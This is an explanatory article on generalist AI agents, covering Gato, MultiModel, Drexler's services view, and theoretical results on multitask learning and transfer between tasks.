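# Generalist agents: training one model to do many tasks

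## What is a generalist agent, and why build one?

A generalist agent is a single AI model that performs many different tasks with one set of weights, including tasks that require it to act. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and after training they determine how the network responds to any input. A well-known example is Gato, from the AI laboratory DeepMind. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports that this one network could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Most earlier systems were specialists, trained for one task or domain, such as recognising faces.

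Whether one generalist should replace many specialist models depends on the benefits of shared training. The only benefit may be having fewer models to build and maintain. But shared training may also help the model learn new tasks faster, or do some tasks without any training on them.

### Tasks, policies and bodies

A task is a kind of problem with its own inputs, outputs and measure of success. In an Atari game, the input is the screen, the outputs are button presses and the measure is the score. An agent is a system whose outputs affect what it observes next. A program that plays the game is an agent because its button presses change the screen, unlike a program that labels photographs, whose labels don't affect the next photograph it receives. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In a generalist agent, that rule is a neural network. An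 embodiment is the body an agent controls, with its own sensors and movements. A robot arm with a gripper and a four-legged walking robot are different embodiments, and they need quite different motor commands to push a box to the left.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the task g and the history h of everything the agent has seen and done so far. Including g lets one policy serve many tasks, because the same history can lead to different actions when the instruction changes. Each task also has a reward function, r_g(s, a), which scores taking action a when the environment is in state s. The aim is a single policy that maximises the expected sum of these rewards over an episode, averaged across tasks and environments (different kitchens, for example).

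Because the target is an average, a policy can score well overall and still do very badly on some tasks. The formula also doesn't specify which tasks the average covers. Zhu wants it to include tasks and environments the agent has never encountered, but a developer could compute it over the training tasks alone, and the two averages can be very different.

### One architecture or one set of weights

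An architecture is the plan of a network: how many layers it has, of what kinds, and how they connect. One architecture can yield any number of models, since training it on different data produces different weights. Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *One Model To Learn Them All*, did this both ways with a network they named MultiModel. They trained it once on eight tasks together, then trained fresh copies on single tasks. The fresh copies were specialists that happened to have the same plan. Only the joint run produced one set of weights that did everything, which is what a generalist needs. (MultiModel was still not an agent, because all its tasks were of the labelling and translating sort.)

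This kind of joint training is called multitask learning. One model is trained on several tasks at once, and the tasks share some or all of its weights. Transfer is the effect that training on some tasks has on performance at another. It is positive if training on English–German translation makes a model better at English–French, and negative if training on one video game makes it worse at another.

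Many current models are trained in two stages. Pretraining is training on a large mixed dataset, such as text from millions of web pages. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as a few thousand medical questions with good answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a company that fine-tunes the same pretrained model separately for medicine and for law ends up with two specialist models. If it fine-tunes one model on both datasets together, it still has one general model.

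### From multitask learning to general agents

Before the systems that made the idea famous, *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) described training a network on related tasks in parallel. The tasks share a representation, an internal encoding of the input, so what the network learns for one task can help with the others. For the next twenty years, most such work stayed inside one domain. As Kaiser and colleagues pointed out, researchers combined translation tasks with other translation tasks and vision tasks with other vision tasks.

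MultiModel handled eight tasks across text, images and sound: speech recognition, labelling photographs from the large ImageNet collection, captioning images, parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and four kinds of translation. Small sub-networks, one for each type of data, converted the inputs into a common format, and a shared body did most of the computation. The designers started each answer with a command token, such as *To-English* or *To-Parse-Tree*, to specify which kind of output the network should produce.

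*One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018) proposed a design, called ONE, that would also act and would keep learning new skills throughout its life. To learn a skill, the system first copies the network and trains the copy on the new task, by slow trial and error if necessary. The copy may forget older skills in the process. The system then retrains the main network on recordings of the copy performing the new skill, mixed with recordings of earlier versions performing the old ones. This retraining needs no further interaction with the environment, which is usually the part that takes the most resources. Schmidhuber also expected that fitting many skills into one limited network would force related skills in the proposed system to share subroutines, and that these subroutines would greatly speed up the learning of later, similar skills.

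Large language models achieved breadth more simply, by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. That writing contains translations, arithmetic, computer code and accounts of what people did and what happened next, so a single training objective covers many tasks. In October 2026, Zhu described language models that, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward), reason, use tools and solve problems over many steps of interaction. Zhu also describes a newer family of models, aimed largely at robots, that learn to predict what will happen and to choose actions within one system.

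### The case for a single model

The most practical argument for a generalist agent is that it could save labour. Kaiser and colleagues complained that each new deep learning problem required architecture research and then a long period of tuning. Their MultiModel used the same settings for all its training runs, but it still relied on hand design, with separate sub-networks for each type of data and three kinds of layer drawn from different fields. Gato later removed much of this hand design by turning all its data into one sequence of tokens.

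A second benefit is that training on tasks with many examples can improve performance on a task with few. When Kaiser and colleagues trained their network on parsing alone, it got 11.7% of sentences completely right; when they trained it on all the tasks together, it got 14.5%. Some gain is unsurprising because the translation tasks contain a lot of text. It is more surprising that adding only ImageNet, a collection of photographs, raised the score to 12.7%. The researchers conjectured that parsing and image classification share some basic computations. The jointly trained network was also bigger, so some of the gain from joint training may come from size. It had 240 "experts", small sub-networks from which it selects a few for each input, while the single-task versions had 60.

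The shortage of data is worse in robotics. A robot that learns from scratch by trial and error needs a lot of practice, and a real kitchen is harder to reset than a video game. Zhu gives this as a reason to learn from whatever experience is available, including ordinary video without robots.

The argument that draws on the longest history is in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research. Sutton observes that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of the problem. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition,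 statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning continued the trend. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that building researchers' own ideas about thinking into a system helps at first but later holds back progress.

Sutton's essay is about general methods, which can still produce very narrow systems, such as the 1997 chess program that could only play chess. People often cite the essay in favour of generalist models, but the conclusion that one model should do everything requires a further assumption. One has to assume that dividing work into separate tasks, each with its own network, is itself a piece of human design that learning would improve on. That seems plausible, and the success of large language models gives it some support,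 but the history of chess and Go isn't evidence for or against it.

### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defends nearly the opposite view of where general ability will come from. He argues that people want AI for the services it provides, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every competence. A large enough collection of services could then be general as a whole without any one component being general. One of those services would be developing new services, which is how the collection would handle unforeseen tasks.

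Drexler's argument rests partly on how knowledge is organised. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them in parallel, and a company gains little by merging the daily work of its chemists and accountants. Drexler expects the same of machines. A single system that did both jobs would have to divide the labour internally, where engineers could no longer inspect the division. With separate systems, engineers can test each one alone and use one to check another, which Drexler considers safer.

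Drexler also describes how such a collection might work. Each task is a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service covers a region of that space, with broader services covering larger regions. The system represents an incoming request as a list of numbers, finds the service whose list is nearest, and passes the request to it. If no service covers the request, a development service builds one, which takes longer.

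Drexler cites a translation network with thousands of experts as evidence that specialisation comes naturally. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of text without anyone assigning them roles. This is a good observation, but it is equally compatible with the claim that joint training helps, because the experts learned together inside one network. MultiModel used the same kind of expert layer.

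The two positions are also closer than they first appear. Drexler mainly argues against an autonomous agent that rewrites itself and pursues its own goals, and the definition of a generalist agent doesn't require any of this. Drexler also doesn't object to broad knowledge, and thinks a translation service would benefit from training on history, chemistry and engineering. The two sides still disagree about how much one system should cover. Drexler predicts diminishing returns from extending one system across all human knowledge, and would find it surprising if one architecture were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. On that view, the best systems for unrelated tasks will stay separate, and broad ability will come from coordinating them. Supporters of the single model should instead expect general models to close the gap with specialists as computing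 power grows, and each added task to make the next one easier to learn.

Both sides have gained some support since 2019. One language model now translates, summarises and writes code, a far wider range of tasks than each specialised service handled in 2019. But Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with having seen, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services. Drexler's own later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, argues that systems made of several components have become dominant. However, the essay also describes models copied into thousands of different roles, and when a system's components are copies of one general model, its success is no evidence against general training. That success shows how companies assemble products, not whether learning one task helps with another.

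### Three tests

Claims about generalist agents tend to run together three results that need separate evidence.

*Matching specialists* means the general model does its training tasks as well as models trained on each task alone. *Faster learning* means it learns a new task from less data than a model trained from scratch. *Zero-shot transfer* means it performs a new task without any training data for that task. To test for either of the last two, researchers need a held-out task, which they deliberately exclude from training.

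A model that only matches specialists is a convenience, since there is one system to maintain instead of many. Faster learning reduces the work needed for each new task. Zero-shot transfer removes the need to develop anything for the new task. If it held between tasks as different as chemistry and accounting, it would be the hardest result to reconcile with Drexler's prediction.

MultiModel shows that a system can match specialists and still have no way of doing a new task. Its accuracy was close to that of single-task versions of the same network, with 66% against 67% on ImageNet and 72% against 71% on the pieces of text in English–German translation. The choice of specialists matters, though, because MultiModel fell short of the best ones of the day, with 86% against 95% on a more lenient ImageNet measure that allows five guesses. Command tokens specified which task MultiModel should do,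 and the network learned a list of numbers for each token during training. A new *To-Spanish* command would have no such list, so the network couldn't use it, even if it equaled every specialist on German and French.

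## How did Gato learn 604 tasks with one network?

Gato, which DeepMind released in May 2022, left out most of MultiModel's hand-designed parts. DeepMind converted text, pictures, button presses and robot movements into one long sequence of tokens, and trained a single transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to continue the sequence by predicting what comes next from the tokens before it. Many of Gato's scores were modest even in 2022, but it became the standard example of a generalist agent. Researchers quickly began to argue about whether its skills helped one another at all.

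### From sensor readings to tokens

A token is one item in the sequence, and Gato represents most tokens as whole numbers. *A Generalist Agent* describes a different conversion for each type of data. A standard program splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999. Button presses are already whole numbers, in the range from 0 to 1,023. The two ranges overlap, so the same number can represent part of a word in a caption or a joystick move in a game, and the network has to use the rest of the sequence to distinguish them. Gato cuts pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, and a small sub-network turns each square into a list of values that the transformer can process, instead of a single whole number.

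Continuous readings, such as the angle of a joint, need rounding, because they can take any value at all. Gato rounds them to one of 1,024 levels. If the readings don't already lie between −1 and 1, it first compresses them with a formula called mu-law encoding, which engineers originally developed for telephone signals:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(μ|x| + 1) / log(μM + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256

Here x is the reading, |x| is its size and sgn(x) is its sign, +1 or −1. If a joint sensor reads 2.0, the top of the fraction is log(100 × 2.0 + 1) = log 201, or about 5.303. The bottom is log(100 × 256 + 1) = log 25,601, or about 10.150, and dividing gives 0.5225. Gato splits the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0. The value 0.5225 is at position (0.5225 + 1) / 2 × 1,024, or about 779.5, which falls in bin 779. Gato then adds 32,000 so that sensor tokens don't overlap with the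 text vocabulary, which gives token 32,779.

The logarithm makes the bins narrow for small readings and wide for large ones. Every reading between about 1.98 and 2.02 becomes token 32,779, whereas a single bin near 200 covers about 4 units. Greater precision for small readings makes sense because a small error in a small movement can topple a stack of blocks.

In a control task, each time step adds the tokens for what the agent observed, then a separator, then the tokens for what it did. A game screen of 80 by 64 pixels gives 20 image patches, so with the separator and one button press, one step takes 22 tokens. Gato's context, the stretch of sequence it can use at once, is 1,024 tokens. It holds about 46 of these steps, or roughly three seconds of play if the agent chooses 15 moves a second. The short context later limited what Gato could do with new tasks.

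### Learning by imitation

Gato learns by predicting the next token, with one restriction. It only has to predict text and actions. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

L(θ) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

where θ stands for the network's weights, b runs over the sequences in a batch and l over the positions in each sequence. The term p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1)) is the probability the network gives to the correct token s_l after reading everything before it. The mask m(b, l) is 1 if the token is text or an action that the recorded agent took, and 0 if it is part of an image or a sensor reading. When the network gives the correct button press a probability of 0.9, that token adds only about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6.

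Gato learned control tasks by behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to imitate recorded actions. The loss contains no reward, so Gato learns to copy bad moves as well as good ones. For some environments, the researchers therefore kept only recordings that scored at least 80% of what the expert could achieve.

Later experiments suggest that leaving observations out of the loss wasn't the best choice. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built JAT, an open model in Gato's style, and tested whether it should also predict its next observation. On six tasks, giving this extra prediction a small weight in the loss raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's. A large weight lowered the scores.

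### Showing the network which task is meant

The observations in a sequence may not reveal which task Gato should do. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the same arm with the same sensors might have to open a drawer or press a button. Gato's designers therefore put part of another recording in front of the sequence as a prompt. During training, they did this for a quarter of the sequences, using a recording of the same agent doing the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the recording, which could show the finished result, and half from a random point.

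To run Gato as a policy, an operator starts with a demonstration of the desired task. *A Generalist Agent* then describes a loop:

1. The environment supplies an observation, which the system converts to tokens and adds to the sequence.
2. Gato generates the action one token at a time. An arm with five controls needs five tokens.
3. The system converts those tokens back into a button press or a set of motor commands and carries them out.
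4. The environment changes, supplies a new observation, and the loop repeats.

The demonstration serves the same purpose as MultiModel's command token but is more flexible, because even a demonstration of a new task contains information about what to do. Demonstrations may matter less than Gato's designers expected. Gallouédec and colleagues ran JAT without any prompt and found that it could usually identify the task anyway. JAT never learned a few Meta-World tasks, such as basketball, and the researchers suspect that it couldn't tell which task it was supposed to be doing.

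### What went into the training

The 604 tasks consist of 596 control tasks and 8 vision and language datasets. Recordings of the control tasks made up about 85% of the training mixture and contained about 63 million episodes, each a complete attempt at a task. Most came from specialist agents that had each learned a single task by reinforcement learning. The remaining 15% was web text, captioned images and questions about pictures.

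The figure of 604 overstates how varied Gato's training was, because about three-fifths of the control tasks came from two sources. DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D simulator, supplied 254 of them. The DM Control Suite, a collection of physics exercises, supplied another 110 in four versions: one with direct readings of the body's position, one with camera images, and two with randomly altered bodies. Still, Gato also trained on Atari games, block-pushing puzzles, written instructions in a grid world and a real robot arm, and no earlier network had covered as much.

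Gato had 1.2 billion parameters (weights) in 24 layers, which was small for its time. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released two years earlier, had 175 billion.

### How Gato compared with specialists

The researchers scored each control task on a scale where 0% is the score of a random policy and 100% is the score of the expert that supplied the recordings. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. A policy with half the expert's score would be a poor replacement for the expert, but the result does show that one set of weights can hold hundreds of working skills.

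The results varied a lot between domains. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, Gato scored over 80% on nearly all levels. On the hardest level it scored 75%, compared with 90% for a network trained on that level alone. In Meta-World it passed half the expert's score on 44 of 45 tasks. On Atari it reached the average human score on 23 games.

DeepMind also trained a model of the same size on Atari recordings alone, and it reached human level on 44 games. In the other seven, the agents that supplied the recordings were below human level, so the Atari-only model did about as well as an imitator could be expected to. Gato, with the same architecture, reached human level on about half as many games. Atari made up only about a fifth of its training mixture, so it trained less on the games and had to share its weights with other tasks. The comparison can't separate these two causes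 from a third, that learning the other tasks actively interfered with learning the games.

On the real robot, Gato matched a specialist at stacking a red block on a blue one, using shapes that were missing from the training data. Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time, and a model trained only for stacking succeeded 49% of the time. A later DeepMind paper, *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), also found little difference on a related stacking test, with 78% for Gato and 79% for the specialist.

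### How Gato did on new tasks

Gato's designers wanted it to learn a new task from a demonstration in the prompt, without any change to its weights. But demonstrations take many tokens, and too little of one fits into Gato's 1,024-token context, so they fine-tuned the model on examples of each new task instead. Their experiments therefore test whether earlier training helps Gato learn new tasks faster, and they give almost no evidence on zero-shot transfer. The closest evidence is from the test with unseen block shapes, but those were new objects in a task the network had already learned.

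The main experiment used four held-out tasks and a smaller version of Gato with 364 million parameters. The researchers compared four starting points for fine-tuning: a network pretrained on all the data, one pretrained only on data from the same domain as the new task, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with no pretraining.

| Held-out task | Result |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (DM Control Suite) | All data worked best, then same-domain data; text and images gave no benefit |
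| Assembling parts with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | All data worked best, by a smaller margin; text and images did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world (DeepMind Lab) | Same-domain data was already enough to come near the maximum score |
| Boxing (Atari) | No pretraining worked best |

Much of the benefit came from closely related tasks. Adding all the other domains helped a little more on the first two tasks and made no visible difference on the third. Pretraining on text and images alone did help with collecting apples, perhaps because DeepMind Lab's images look somewhat like photographs. This is the one hint of transfer from less closely related data. The researchers similarly suggested that pretraining on images didn't help with boxing because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data. However, four tasks are a small sample, and only one of them was an Atari game.

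Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers wanted it to stack blue on green with a real robot. After they fine-tuned it on 500 human demonstrations, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time. That network would move towards the blue block and sometimes pick it up, but it almost never finished with a stable stack.

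This is strong evidence that pretraining made learning faster, but weaker evidence that pretraining on many different tasks helped. Gato had already trained on about 400,000 episodes of stacking with the same type of robot, real and simulated. As Bousmalis and colleagues point out, its fine-tuning also included simulated episodes of the new task. A better test of generalist pretraining would compare Gato with a network pretrained only on stacking, but the 0.5% score comes from a network with no pretraining.

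### "The game is over"

Gato's release set off an argument about human-level AI that went well beyond the model's results. The Decoder reported that Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had worked on Gato, declared on Twitter that the game was over and that progress towards human-level AI was now "all about scale". He gave a fairly long list of what this involved, including better memory, more types of data and faster models. Two of his colleagues, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, would not make a prediction when MIT Technology Review asked them whether Gato was a step towards human-level AI (*The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model*, 2022).

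The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022), replied that large models still made errors no person would make. For example, one image generator couldn't reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue cube. He also quoted Murray Shanahan of DeepMind, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would be enough. Much larger models can now handle examples like the cubes, so de Freitas's broad bet on scale looks better now than it did in 2022. But those models learned mainly from huge amounts of text and were then trained further for particular abilities. Their success doesn't show that mixing Atari recordings with robot recordings makes a network better at either.

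The Next Web (2022) raised a narrower objection that is harder to answer, comparing Gato to a games console that can store 600 different games. On this view, Gato is a collection of separate skills stored in one file. Most of its control data came from existing specialist models, and combining them was distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. Someone with all the specialists could instead store them on a disk with a short program to select the right one, and fine-tune the closest one for each new task. Joint training is worthwhile only if Gato outperforms this arrangement, and DeepMind didn't test whether it does.

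The specialist networks aren't always available, since recordings may come from people or from agents whose weights nobody kept. Some specialists also rely on information that exists only inside a simulator, such as the exact position of every block, so they can't run on a real robot, but a network trained on their recordings can. These are good practical reasons to train a model like Gato, but they would hold even if learning one task didn't help with any other. Jacob Andreas, who works on AI and language processing at MIT, made a similar distinction when he told MIT Technology Review that doing many different things is very different from adapting to tasks unlike those in training.

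DeepMind's researchers deliberately kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time. Gato has to run the whole network once for every token of an action, so a larger network would take too long between movements. (Later robot models often use flow matching, which generates a stretch of movement at once.) The researchers expected better hardware to raise the limit, and thought a larger Gato might close the gap with the Atari-only model. Their tests gave this some support, since among versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters, the larger ones did better after the same amount of training data.

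That answer works better for the first test than for the second. A larger network could well store more games without loss. But the four held-out tasks ran in simulation, so the real-time limit didn't apply to them, and the model tested was less than a third of Gato's full size. The researchers could have used a larger network for these tasks, but whether it would have transferred better remained unknown.

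### Later results that bear on the dispute

JAT's results partly test the argument that Gato was limited by its size. JAT was about a sixth as large as Gato, and it averaged 31.1% of the expert's score on Atari, against 30.9% for Gato. On Meta-World it was well behind, with 62.8% against 87.0%. Gallouédec and colleagues warn that the two teams measured against different experts, so small differences mean little. Still, if a much smaller network did about as well on Atari, size can't have been the only thing holding Gato back there. Gallouédec and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that they knew of no work demonstrating transfer between domains as different as games, text and robots.

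RoboCat's results suggest that Gato's training mixture was too broad for a network of its size. Bousmalis and colleagues used Gato's architecture and number of parameters, but trained the network on robot manipulation alone. Fine-tuned on the same 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue object on a green one, a version of RoboCat succeeded 88% of the time, compared with Gato's 60%. Training on more kinds of robot task then improved RoboCat's performance on the original ones, a positive transfer that Gato's experiments had mostly not shown. The comparison with Gato doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Bousmalis and colleagues also changed how the network processed images and trained it to predict future ones.

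*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) reported the most awkward result for Gato-style training with Retrieve and Play, a method that has no trained policy. Given a few demonstrations in a new environment, the method finds the recorded moment most similar to the present one and repeats the action taken there. Across games and simulated robots, it matched or beat the leading generalist agents. JAT barely improved on unseen environments, even after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. In Atari, Retrieve and Play had some help from a network trained on photographs, which it used to compare screens, but it had no training on other games.

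Sridhar and colleagues still pretrained a transformer, REGENT, across 145 environments, teaching it to choose actions using the most similar recorded moments as context. When the present situation closely matches a recorded one, REGENT mostly repeats the recorded action, and when the match is poor it relies more on the transformer. It outperformed JAT in unseen environments without any fine-tuning, with fewer parameters and far less training data. REGENT also avoids the problem that had stopped Gato from learning from its prompt, because it puts only the relevant parts of a demonstration into the context. Researchers have since developed other multi-domain agents, such as Vintix II, with the aim of adapting to new environments.

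Agents built on language models start with much broader knowledge than Gato had, and they do transfer skills between environments. For *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers trained such agents by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in others. Most improved in the new environments, even when these required different knowledge and actions. For example, training on a question-answering task that involved searching also helped in a simulated online shop, where the agent again has to write good search queries. The agents were still much better in the environments they had trained in.

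## Why should learning one task help with another?

Transfer is usually explained by the fact that different tasks need some of the same intermediate results. Steering a car and judging the width of a road both require finding the road's edges, so a network trained on both tasks can learn to find edges from examples of either. On this account, whether learning to stack blocks helps with folding cloth depends on how much the two tasks have in common and whether the network learns what they share.

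### Shared features and small heads

In the simplest design, a network has one large shared part and a small separate part, called a head, for each task. The shared part turns the input, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called features, which make up the shared representation. One feature might record where the left edge of the road is. Each head computes an answer for its task from those features. During training, errors on a task change the shared weights and that task's head, but not the other heads. To add a task, a developer can keep the shared part fixed and train a new head, which has far fewer weights than the shared part. Computer vision researchers have long done this with networks pretrained on ImageNet.

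Most of the theory of transfer concerns networks with heads. Gato has none, so the theory applies to models like it only by analogy.

### What the extra tasks contribute

Caruana tested the design on a simulated driving problem. The input was a single line of 32 pixels from an image of a road, and the main task was to predict the steering direction. He added eight other tasks, such as locating the road's edges and centre, and trained one network on all nine. This joint network had a steering error of 0.058. Networks of four sizes trained on steering alone had errors averaging 0.080, and the best reached 0.069. All the networks trained on the same images, and the only extra information the joint network received was the correct answers to the added tasks.

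Training on both tasks helps partly because it provides more data about the features they share. Suppose the answers in the training data are noisy, and two tasks both depend on the position of the left edge. Each answer is a noisy measurement of that position, so training on both tasks averages out some of the noise. If the noise is independent and equally strong in each task, using two tasks halves its variance. With less noise, the network can also learn more reliably which pixels matter for the feature.

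A feature can also be easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another, perhaps because the second task uses it in a more complicated way. When a network trains on both tasks, the first task puts the feature in the shared layer, where the head for the second can use it. Caruana calls this eavesdropping.

Joint training also biases a network towards solutions that work for all its tasks, though this bias is fairly easy to upset. Training starts from random weights, and several quite different solutions may work equally well for one task. Caruana built two artificial tasks that each had two good solutions, one that worked for both tasks and a private one that worked only for its own. Networks trained on both tasks usually learned the common solution. But when he changed the first task so that training strongly favoured its private solution, the networks usually learned a private solution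 for the second task too.

The extra outputs might have helped the driving network for a reason unrelated to their content, such as adding useful noise to training. To check, Caruana shuffled the extra tasks' answers among the images so that they no longer matched the road shown. The advantage disappeared, which is good evidence that the network benefited from information in the related tasks. But those tasks were very closely related, since all nine concerned the same strip of road, and two of them still gained nothing from joint training.

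### Splitting the cost of learning features

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gave an early general theory of these gains. Any learner needs a bias, meaning some restriction on the solutions it considers, and engineers usually choose it by hand. In Baxter's model, the learner instead searches for a bias that leaves good solutions available for many related tasks, which are drawn at random from a source called an environment. Baxter proves that a bias that works well on enough training tasks, with enough examples of each, will probably work well on new tasks from the same environment. In one experiment he describes, a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters was then used, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

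The guarantee limits only the average error, so results on some tasks can be very bad. If the average error across the environment is 0.05, up to a tenth of the tasks could have an error of 0.5. The guarantee also covers only new tasks from the same environment.

When the bias is a set of neural-network features, the number of examples needed for each task scales with a + b/n, where a is the number needed if the right features are already known, b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets, and n is the number of tasks. The b/n term shrinks as tasks are added because examples from every task help find the shared features.

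A linear example shows the size of the saving. Suppose each of 100 tasks is to predict a number from 1,000 inputs, by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Separate models have 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 weights. Now suppose all the tasks depend on the same 10 features, each of which is itself a weighted sum of the inputs. The shared part has 1,000 × 10 weights and each head has 10, so the whole model has

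1,000 × 10 + 10 × 100 = 11,000 weights.

That is 110 per task instead of 1,000. Baxter's formula gives the same figure if a is 10 and b is 10,000.

With only 10 tasks, sharing would save nothing, because the shared model would have 10,100 weights and the separate models together would have 10,000. Any 10 linear tasks can be expressed with 10 features, but we make a substantial assumption about the world when we suppose that 100 tasks need only 10. The saving depends on that assumption being at least roughly true.

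### The cost of a new task

Baxter's guarantee for new tasks requires the number of training tasks to grow with b. Developers more often have a modest number of tasks and a great many examples of each. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, found a bound that suits this situation better. In their procedure, a learner first trains a shared part and t heads, using n examples of each of t tasks. It then freezes the shared part and trains a new head on m examples of a new task. The excess error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most about

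Õ( (1/ν) · √[ (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t) ] + √[ C(F) / m ] )

C(H) is the complexity of the shared part, which in simple cases is close to its number of weights, and C(F) is the complexity of one head. Õ means the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The fraction under the first root equals C(H)/(n·t) + C(F)/n, because the model learns the shared part from all n·t training examples, while it learns each training task's head from only that task's n examples. The second root is the error from learning the new task's head from the m new examples. A model that learns the new task alone must learn both the shared part and the head from those m examples, so its error is about √[(C(H) + C(F))/m].

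The remaining factor, ν, measures the diversity of the training tasks. A flaw in the learned representation can hardly affect the training tasks but cause large errors on a new one. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore compare the average error a flaw adds on the training tasks with the most it could add on a new task. If ν is 0.1, a flaw that adds 0.01 to the average training error could add as much as 0.1 to the error on a new task.

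*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020), by the same three researchers, proves a sharper result for linear tasks. If the training tasks are diverse, the squared error on a new task is about dr²/n₁ + r/n₂, where d is the number of inputs, r the number of features, n₁ the total number of training examples and n₂ the number of examples of the new task. In the example above, d is 1,000 and r is 10. Suppose each of the 100 training tasks has 10,000 examples and the new task has 100. The error is then 100,000/1,000,000 + 10/100 = 0.2. Learning the new task alone gives an error of d/n₂, or 1,000/100 = 10, and would take 5,000 examples to reach 0.2. The formulas omit constants, so these figures are useful only for comparison. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar result at the same time.

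These results explain how a general model could learn new tasks faster. They don't explain zero-shot transfer, because the last term of each formula is infinite when there are no examples of the new task. Something else, such as a written instruction, would have to take the place of the new head.

### When a new task needs an eleventh feature

Suppose the correct answer for a new task is 0.8 times one of the 10 shared features plus 0.6 times an eleventh feature that no training task used. If the two features vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the answer also has a variance of 1. The best possible head predicts the first term but leaves a mean squared error of 0.6² = 0.36. More examples can't reduce this error while the shared part stays frozen. Fine-tuning the shared part could add the missing feature, but the model would have to learn its 1,000 weights from the new task's data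 alone, and the 100 examples that were enough for a head with 10 weights are far too few.

In *Provable Meta-Learning*, Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that if the training tasks use all the features but one, no example contains any information about the missing feature. The model could have excellent scores on all 100 tasks, and the developer could not tell from the training data that it had failed to learn that feature.

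Recent experiments confirm that training scores are a poor guide to later usefulness. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) compared pairs of image representations, one of which had been trained with an extra objective, to preserve distinctions that later tasks would need. Scores on the original task differed by only 0.004 on average. But when the researchers trained new heads on a few examples of other tasks, the representations trained with the extra objective scored 0.17 higher. With plentiful examples, the benefit shrank to 0.02, which could be chance. A general model that matches specialists on its training tasks may therefore still be a poor starting point for new ones, and adding such an objective requires some idea of what those new tasks will be.

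A feature that only one training task uses is a less extreme case. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) considers a set of linear tasks in which one task depends on one feature and all the others depend on a second. With 1,000 inputs, 100 tasks and 10,000 examples of each task, the older bound on the error in recovering both features is √(1,000 × 100/10,000), or about 3.2. The error can't exceed 1, so that bound guarantees nothing. The paper's new bound is √(1,000/10,000), or about 0.32, leaving out constants.

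The new bound doesn't depend on the number of tasks. The learner can recover the rare feature only about as well as it could from that feature's own task, so the other 99 tasks don't help. If there are far more tasks than examples of each, adding more tasks of the common kind makes the bound worse. Cai and colleagues assume that the tasks share exactly the same features and that the learner knows how many features there are, so the numbers won't carry over to a real agent, though the general lesson probably will. For example, Gato's many DeepMind Lab tasks may have added little diversity for their number.

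### Whether the training tasks cover enough

The bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues rests on assumptions that don't hold for a generalist agent. It assumes that the inputs for every task come from the same distribution, whereas Gato's range from Atari screens to joint angles. It also assumes that one representation serves all the tasks, including the new one. And ν is defined relative to a particular set of future tasks. A developer whose system will recognise more characters of a known script can estimate whether the training tasks cover what is needed. But if users can ask an agent to do anything, nobody can list the future tasks, so nobody can calculate ν in advance.

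Coverage may be easier if tasks consist of reusable steps. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers tasks with T steps, where each step is one of D possible operations, so there are D^T tasks. It proves that training on D ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks can be enough for a model to learn any of the others from some demonstrations. With 10 operations and 5 steps, about 86 training tasks would cover the 100,000 possible tasks. That is roughly how many random tasks it takes to be 99% sure of seeing every operation at every step. An operation that never appeared in training would cause the same problem as the eleventh feature.

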